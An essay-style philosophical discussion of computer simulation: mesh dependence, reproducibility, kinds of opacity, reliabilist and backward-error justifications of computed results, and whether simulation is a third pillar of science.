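Even when a run is perfectly repeatable, its result depends on the mesh, the grid used to discretise the equations. Too coarse a mesh in one region can produce artefacts that nobody recognises as such, and a solution that is stable on one mesh may be unstable on another. Kaminski and his co-authors give the example of ocean current simulations, which contained far more eddies in 2017 than in the 1980s because the older computers could not handle such fine meshes. A still finer mesh would reveal more eddies, which may or may not noticeably alter the global currents. The importance of fine detail also depends on the simulation's purpose. An engineer may sometimes be able to ignore small eddies, but not when predicting the noise of an aircraft taking off.

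Johannes Lenhard and Uwe Küster, in *Reproducibility and the Concept of Numerical Solution* (2019), illustrate this with simulations of the Labrador Sea at mesh widths of 4/3, 1/3 and 1/12 of a degree (from about 150 down to 9 kilometres north to south). Eddies become increasingly dominant as the mesh gets finer. The finest mesh has 256 times as many grid columns as the coarsest and usually needs shorter time steps as well, so modellers seldom have the computing resources to test whether a further refinement would matter.

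Ludwig's case involves all three forms of opacity. Scientists at several sites develop ICON, and none of them oversees the whole program (social opacity). Its users depend on compilers, libraries and processors whose workings they don't know in detail (technical opacity). And nobody can tell from the equations how the simulated weather will develop, or which instabilities the discretisation has added (mathematical opacity). Ludwig's later diagnosis lets us say what each contributed. The differences had a technical origin, the mathematics made them large, and the division of labour made the cause harder to find. If he was right about the cause, the technical part could be removed, as the authors' account would predict. They also warn that once the dominant problem is gone, it may still be unclear which others remain.

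### What does a numerical solution solve?

Lenhard and Küster argue that problems with reproducibility should change how people think about simulation. They consider the usual definition of a simulation as the numerical solution of a mathematical model misleading. An exact solution covers a whole family of cases, as the pipe formula does, and often lets one work backwards. A gunner can use Galileo's parabola, for example, to calculate the angle that will hit a given target. A numerical solution usually does not let one work backwards, and it solves the original equations only together with a particular mesh, adjusted parameters, an algorithm and a piece of software. Modellers choose many of these for practical reasons. For instance, they may add an artificial viscosity to suppress instabilities caused by the mesh, although it can interfere with the real viscosity in the equations.

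Lenhard and Küster argue that one should therefore expect only a degree of reproducibility. Clients of a supercomputing centre often complain when two runs differ, but Lenhard and Küster regard exact identity on parallel machines as the wrong goal. Given the ICON test, they go slightly too far in calling it unattainable. Still, it takes substantial resources and proves only that the program did the same thing twice. Their example from car manufacturing is more worrying, because repeated simulations of the same crash gave significantly different results, and a team that investigated found signs that the software itself was partly responsible. The team could go no further because the code was proprietary. Car makers do not always mind, and Ludwig quotes the response "we do not care, it is not important."

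Different groups may also disagree when each tries to solve the same problem. In a round robin study, Schappals and colleagues (2017) set 24 simple molecular simulation tasks, which five groups carried out independently with eight programs, calculating the density and energy of four simple liquid hydrocarbons from prescribed molecular models. The groups needed several rounds to eliminate gross errors. Most of the remaining differences were small enough for practical use, but many exceeded the statistical uncertainties the groups had calculated for their own results, and a few were unacceptable. Chaos can't explain these differences, since the quantities were averages. The results point to systematic differences in how people and programs carry out a supposedly identical task. In *The cost of prediction*, Lenhard, Stephan and Hasse (2024) see a reproducibility crisis looming in the whole field.

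In his 2025 conference talk *Reproducing Simulations*, Nico Formánek, a philosopher at HLRS, considers how much variation between runs is acceptable. He starts from the principle, proposed by the philosopher Nicolas Fillion and the applied mathematician Robert Corless, that computational error is harmless if it is no larger than the error in the model itself. If a model's humidity values may be wrong by 10 per cent anyway, a 2 per cent difference between runs is harmless. But scientists often know the model's error only through simulation. When two computed solutions diverge, the real system may be sensitive, the equations may be ill-conditioned or the numerical method may be unstable, and scientists can't tell which from the output alone.

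Formánek thinks one can separate these possibilities for the Lorenz equations of 1963. Mathematicians can analyse the equations and estimate the discretisation error, and engineers can build an electrical circuit that obeys the same equations and measure it. Lorenz's 1969 model arguably allows no such independent check, and it is much harder to say how much variation to expect. The question has recently become practical, because physics-based weather models show the 1969 effect but machine-learned ones do not, and some meteorologists have begun to doubt whether it is a property of the atmosphere.

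## What justifies the results of an opaque simulation

Humphreys wrote that no human can "examine and justify every element" of the computation behind a simulation's output. Kaminski, Resch and Küster object that he seems to equate justification with insight, as though scientists could justify a result only by following how it was produced. They distinguish *internalist* justification, which rests on insight into how the elements of an argument connect and has mathematical proof as its model, from *externalist* justification, which rests on the reliability or proven success of the process that produced the result. Someone who can prove Pythagoras's theorem has an internalist justification for using it, while a carpenter who relies on it because his corners have always come out square has an externalist one.

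The objection applies more to Humphreys's early article than to his later views. Durán (2026) notes in *Beyond Transparency* that Humphreys went on to defend a version of reliabilism, the theory that a reliable process is enough to justify the beliefs it produces.

For most internalists in epistemology, justification depends on whether the believer has access to her reasons. By that standard, an engineer who cites a program's test results has given an internalist justification, because she can state her reasons and others can examine them, even though nobody can follow the computation. Kaminski and his co-authors draw the line between internalism and externalism elsewhere, between reasons based on a model's structure and reasons based on its track record.

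### From calculation to experience

According to Kaminski and his co-authors, scientists who compute a model's behaviour instead of analysing it must also justify the result mostly by reliability. Discretisation gives only an approximate solution, so they have to show that the approximation is good enough. A proof of convergence would help by showing that the computed solutions approach the true one as the mesh gets finer. A proof of stability, which Kaminski and his co-authors define as successively finer meshes leading to exactly one limit, would also help. They say that nobody can prove either for the complex applications that matter in practice.

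Mathematicians can prove such things for simple problems. For heat spreading along a uniform rod, the most basic method is stable only if the time step is at most Δx²/(2κ), where Δx is the distance between grid points and κ measures how fast the material conducts heat. Halving the grid spacing therefore cuts the largest stable time step to a quarter. According to the authors, people design methods for harder problems by starting from simplified ones like this.

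The rod is also useful for testing, because its exact solution is known. If the engineer halves the spacing and quarters the time step, the error should normally fall to about a quarter. If the error only halves, the code probably contains a mistake. For a wing or an artery she has no exact solution, so she compares the result with measurements and other models, and checks how much it changes when the parameters change. Often she learns only afterwards how good the approximation was. The authors say that judging whether an algorithm is suitable is a matter of craft experience. Making a good mesh also takes experience, since a mesh that was fine enough everywhere would require too much computation.

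They conclude that mathematics, which people usually regard as independent of experience, comes to depend on it in simulation. Once someone has proved a theorem, her experience no longer matters to its truth. But scientists' confidence that a program solves its equations well enough comes from working with the program. The authors anticipate the objection that mathematicians need experience too, and answer that a mathematician's experience is familiarity with pure structures, while experience in simulation is knowledge of which procedures are reliable.

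They are right about how scientists come to know that a solution is good, but experience does not make it good. Whether a computed value lies within 1 per cent of the true solution depends on the mathematics alone. The idea is also not entirely new, since the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had brought experiment into mathematics.

The authors also conflate the two questions that Frigg and Reiss separated. Engineers use verification to test a program's solution of its equations, and validation to test the equations against the real system. Agreement with measurements supports the equations and the solution together, but errors in the two can cancel. If a coarse mesh slows a simulated flow slightly and the viscosity is set too low, the result may match the data at one speed but not at another.

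### Which errors matter?

The three authors already doubted that every step needs to be checked, and there is even less reason to do so if reliability can justify a result. They point out that a slightly wrong local value in a climate simulation may have no further consequences. Newton's method for finding √2 is a simple example of a procedure that corrects its own errors. It replaces a guess x with (x + 2/x)/2, so a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5. If someone miscalculates this as 1.6, the next three values are 1.425, 1.41425 and 1.414213563, and the last is within a billionth of the right answer.

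Other procedures magnify errors. One starts with 1 − 1/e and, at step n, replaces the current value v with 1 − nv. After ten steps the correct value is about 0.084. Rounding the starting value to 0.632121, an error of less than a millionth, gives about 1.68 instead, because the ten steps multiply the error by 10!, or 3,628,800.

Beisbart is right to be puzzled that Kaminski and his co-authors withdrew their objection to checking every step. Their reason, that nobody knows which errors matter, does not justify Humphreys's definition. They describe this ignorance as a consequence of opacity, so they can't also use it to show that every step is relevant and hence that the simulation is opaque.

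But the problem they describe is real. The steps in the two calculations look equally harmless, yet only Newton's method corrects a small mistake. Seeing this requires analysing the procedures. Near the answer, Newton's method roughly squares a small error, while the other procedure multiplies it by n. Someone who has done this analysis knows which errors matter without checking any steps. Ignorance about errors therefore comes from a lack of insight into structure, which the authors call mathematical opacity, and has little to do with the number of steps.

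### Understanding why an outcome arises

Beisbart calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built it and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. His own definition is therefore also not based on the number of steps. His example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which in one study projected a global-average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100.

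To *know* why the model gave this figure, a scientist needs to know the initial state, the model's equations and that the program solves them well enough, which is manageable. *Understanding* why is much harder, because Beisbart, following the philosopher Alison Hills, also requires the ability to reason about similar cases. The scientist would have to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change for it to be 0.32 metres.

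He illustrates the difference with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still be unable to grasp how the steps are connected or say what would have happened if one had gone wrong. Her position resembles that of Laplace's demon in the Lorenz example.

This is close to the insight that Kaminski, Resch and Küster describe, which is seeing how each element of a model shapes its behaviour. Beisbart makes it more precise by saying what a person with that insight can do. His definition is also broader, since it allows for degrees, applies to laboratory experiments as well as simulations, and covers difficulties that come from the hardware or the program.

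The two accounts may differ over what more computing can achieve. Scientists can answer many what-if questions by changing an assumption and rerunning the model, but Beisbart replies that this takes too much computing time to remove the opacity. He cites a figure of about four hours of processor time per simulated month for a low-resolution HadCM3. At that rate, 110 years would take 220 days. If computing time is the obstacle, a fast enough computer would make the model less opaque, whereas for Kaminski and his co-authors it would only calculate faster. Beisbart could also reply that people should not count a computer's abilities as their own when they ask what they understand, but he leaves that question open.

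His definition also separates opacity from lack of justification. Evidence that HadCM3 solves its equations correctly is part of knowing why the outcome arose, and scientists can often obtain it without being able to answer the what-if questions. This supports the objection that Humphreys should not have equated justification with insight. Scientists can justify a result without insight, but they need insight to explain it and to find faults in the model.

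### Computational reliabilism

Kaminski and his co-authors name reliability as the basis of justification but do not work out a theory of it. Durán and Formanek (2018) supply one in *Grounds for Trust*. They treat a simulation as a justification made up of steps, and call it opaque to someone who does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them (check them in a finite time). For human beings, the relevant limits are time and mental capacity. Beisbart objects that this definition only restates what engineers already know, that nobody can verify a large simulation by hand. The definition also does not cover Susan's problem, since she has surveyed everything.

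Their positive theory, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the epistemologist Alvin Goldman's work. A scientist may justifiably believe a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The comparison slightly overstates the case for simulation, because the machine makes the same drink every time, while scientists often simulate new cases. For example, a program may be reliable for a wing in level flight but unreliable for the same wing close to stalling.

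Goldman does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher who relies on a particular test to be able to say why it is reliable. This requirement fits scientific practice better, but it creates a chain of reasons, and they admit that they cannot say where it ends. It also makes their theory less externalist than it first appears.

They name four sources of reliability:

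- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that different models share
- the history of successful and unsuccessful methods
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into groups linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the group model had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill, because it treated contacts within each group as uniform. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to believe that the models' shared core matches the timing of the real epidemic. That conclusion is too strong, because the models started from the same initial conditions and so could agree and both be wrong.

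The theory is also weakest in cases where Kaminski and his co-authors most need it, such as climate science. Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger sources of justification than expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own. But they say climate data are so scarce that justification in that field comes largely from expertise.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the theory to algorithms in general and contrasts it with transparency, which he calls internalist. He now defines reliability by an algorithm's propensity to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just by its track record. He divides the evidence for reliability into three kinds: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the scientific community.

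Durán's main example shows why a good test score is not enough to justify a program's results. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original score was not simply due to memorising the photographs. He argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because the categories had no connection with what researchers know about crime.

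This is a problem for any view on which proven success alone justifies a result. But asking whether a program embodies sound theory means examining its content, which requires some of the insight that externalist justification was supposed to replace. Durán concedes that he has not settled how to weigh different kinds of evidence or what to do when they conflict.

The 2018 paper is even less specific. It lists useful checks but does not say how often a process must succeed to count as reliable, over what range of cases, or who has to know that it succeeds. It also does not explain how to tell craft experience from habit.

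### Solving a nearby problem exactly

Error analysis is one way to justify a computed result without relying on a record of how it was computed. Suppose a program gives 1.41421356 for √2. Squaring this shows that it is the exact square root of a number about 7 × 10^-9 less than 2, however the program arrived at it. Numerical analysts call this difference the *backward error*, the amount by which the problem would have to change for the computed answer to be exactly right.

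The same idea works for equations of motion. Given dx/dt = f(x), an analyst draws a smooth curve X(t) through the computed values and calculates the remainder

r(t) = dX/dt − f(X)

The curve then solves the equation dX/dt = f(X) + r(t) exactly. If r stays below 10^-8 in a simulation of the Lorenz equations, the computed path is the exact path of a system with a disturbance of at most that size. Lorenz had already ignored far larger effects when he reduced a moving fluid to three variables.

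Fillion and Corless (2014), in *On the epistemological analysis of modeling and computational error*, argue on such grounds that scientists can interpret computational error entirely as modelling error. This allows Formánek to weigh a difference between runs against the model's error.

A small backward error does not guarantee an accurate answer. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = y = 1. The values x = 2 and y = 0 satisfy the first equation exactly and miss the second by only 0.0001, but each value is off by 1. Analysts therefore also need to know the problem's *conditioning*, which is how much small changes in the problem change its solution. If 2.0001 is a measurement with an uncertainty of 0.0001, the data fit both answers, and a better computer would not help. *Explanation and abstraction from a backward-error analytic perspective* argues that backward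 error and conditioning together give an objective criterion for deciding which neighbouring models are as good as the exact one.

This counts against Kaminski, Resch and Küster's claim that once someone has turned an algorithm into a program, only an externalist justification is possible. An analyst who calculates the remainder can follow an argument from premises to conclusion, even though she can't follow the program's steps. The first check that Kaminski and his colleagues list is whether the computed solution satisfies the equations accurately enough, but they don't consider that passing it might provide an internalist justification for a result obtained by externalist means.

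Fillion and Bangu, in *Numerical Methods, Complexity, and Epistemic Hierarchies*, reject as a "persistent myth" the idea that scientists are generally better off with an exact solution. They may be right when scientists only want an accurate number. But the formula for flow through a pipe also shows why a wider pipe carries so much more, and no calculation of backward error would reveal that. Error analysis can justify a result, but it doesn't make the model less opaque.

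It is also much harder to apply to a climate model. A mesh with cells 100 kilometres wide cannot represent individual clouds, so the computation leaves out a significant part of the physics. Modellers approximate the missing processes, and nobody has proven a bound on how strongly rainfall in 2100 depends on those approximations. Here scientists do have to rely largely on tests, comparisons and experience, as Kaminski and his co-authors say, but they do so because this particular problem is difficult and not simply because they used a computer.

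### Why scientists speak of trust

Kaminski (2018), in *Der Erfolg der Modellierung und das Ende der Modelle* ("The success of modelling and the end of models"), connects the change in justification with the way people talk about simulation. He argues that computers allowed scientists to build more complex but also more opaque models, and that the success of this kind of modelling has therefore brought about the end of models in the classical, nineteenth-century sense. He thinks this explains why people now speak so freely of "trusting" simulations. That is plausible, since people don't need to trust a proof they have just followed. But they can trust a badly tested program as easily as a well-tested one, so talk of trust describes the scientists' situation, not whether their confidence is reasonable.

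Resch and Kaminski returned to the subject in 2019 in their introduction to a special issue of *Minds and Machines*. They named three consequences of technological change in simulation and machine learning: methodological opacity, problems with reproducibility, and altered forms of justification. These often occur together, but they need not. For example, rounding may make two runs of the Lorenz equations follow different, unpredictable paths, yet an analyst can show by ordinary mathematics that each path solves a nearby problem.

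### A third pillar of science?

Kaminski, Resch and Küster end their 2018 paper with two strategies for dealing with opacity. The first is to try to reduce it. Better organisation of research may reduce social opacity, and computer scientists can develop methods against technical opacity, but the authors expect future mathematics to remove mathematical opacity only in part, if at all. The second is to become familiar with opacity, accept simulation as a new kind of scientific knowledge, and explore its limits afresh in each application. They conclude that simulation is in this sense "definitely" a third pillar of science beside theory and experiment, not a special case or a mixture of the two.

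Mathematical opacity alone does not show that simulation is a new branch of science. A difference in how scientists obtain and justify results may require new standards without creating a new branch. On the authors' own account, simulation takes its equations from theory and depends on measurements for much of its justification. Theory and experiment also depend on each other, so this dependence does not settle the question, but the authors would need to show what simulation contributes that the other two cannot.

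They also pass over a third way of classifying simulation. Philosophers have long debated whether simulation extends modelling or resembles experiment, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some have recently proposed that simulations are scientific instruments. This proposal fits their view of justification well. People test a microscope on objects they already know before they rely on it to study unknown ones, much as the engineer tests her program on the rod before she simulates a wing. The microscope let scientists see things they could not otherwise have seen, but few would call it a pillar of science. And if externalist mathematics were enough to make simulation a pillar, machine learning and the computer's part in the proof of the four-colour theorem would belong to the same pillar.
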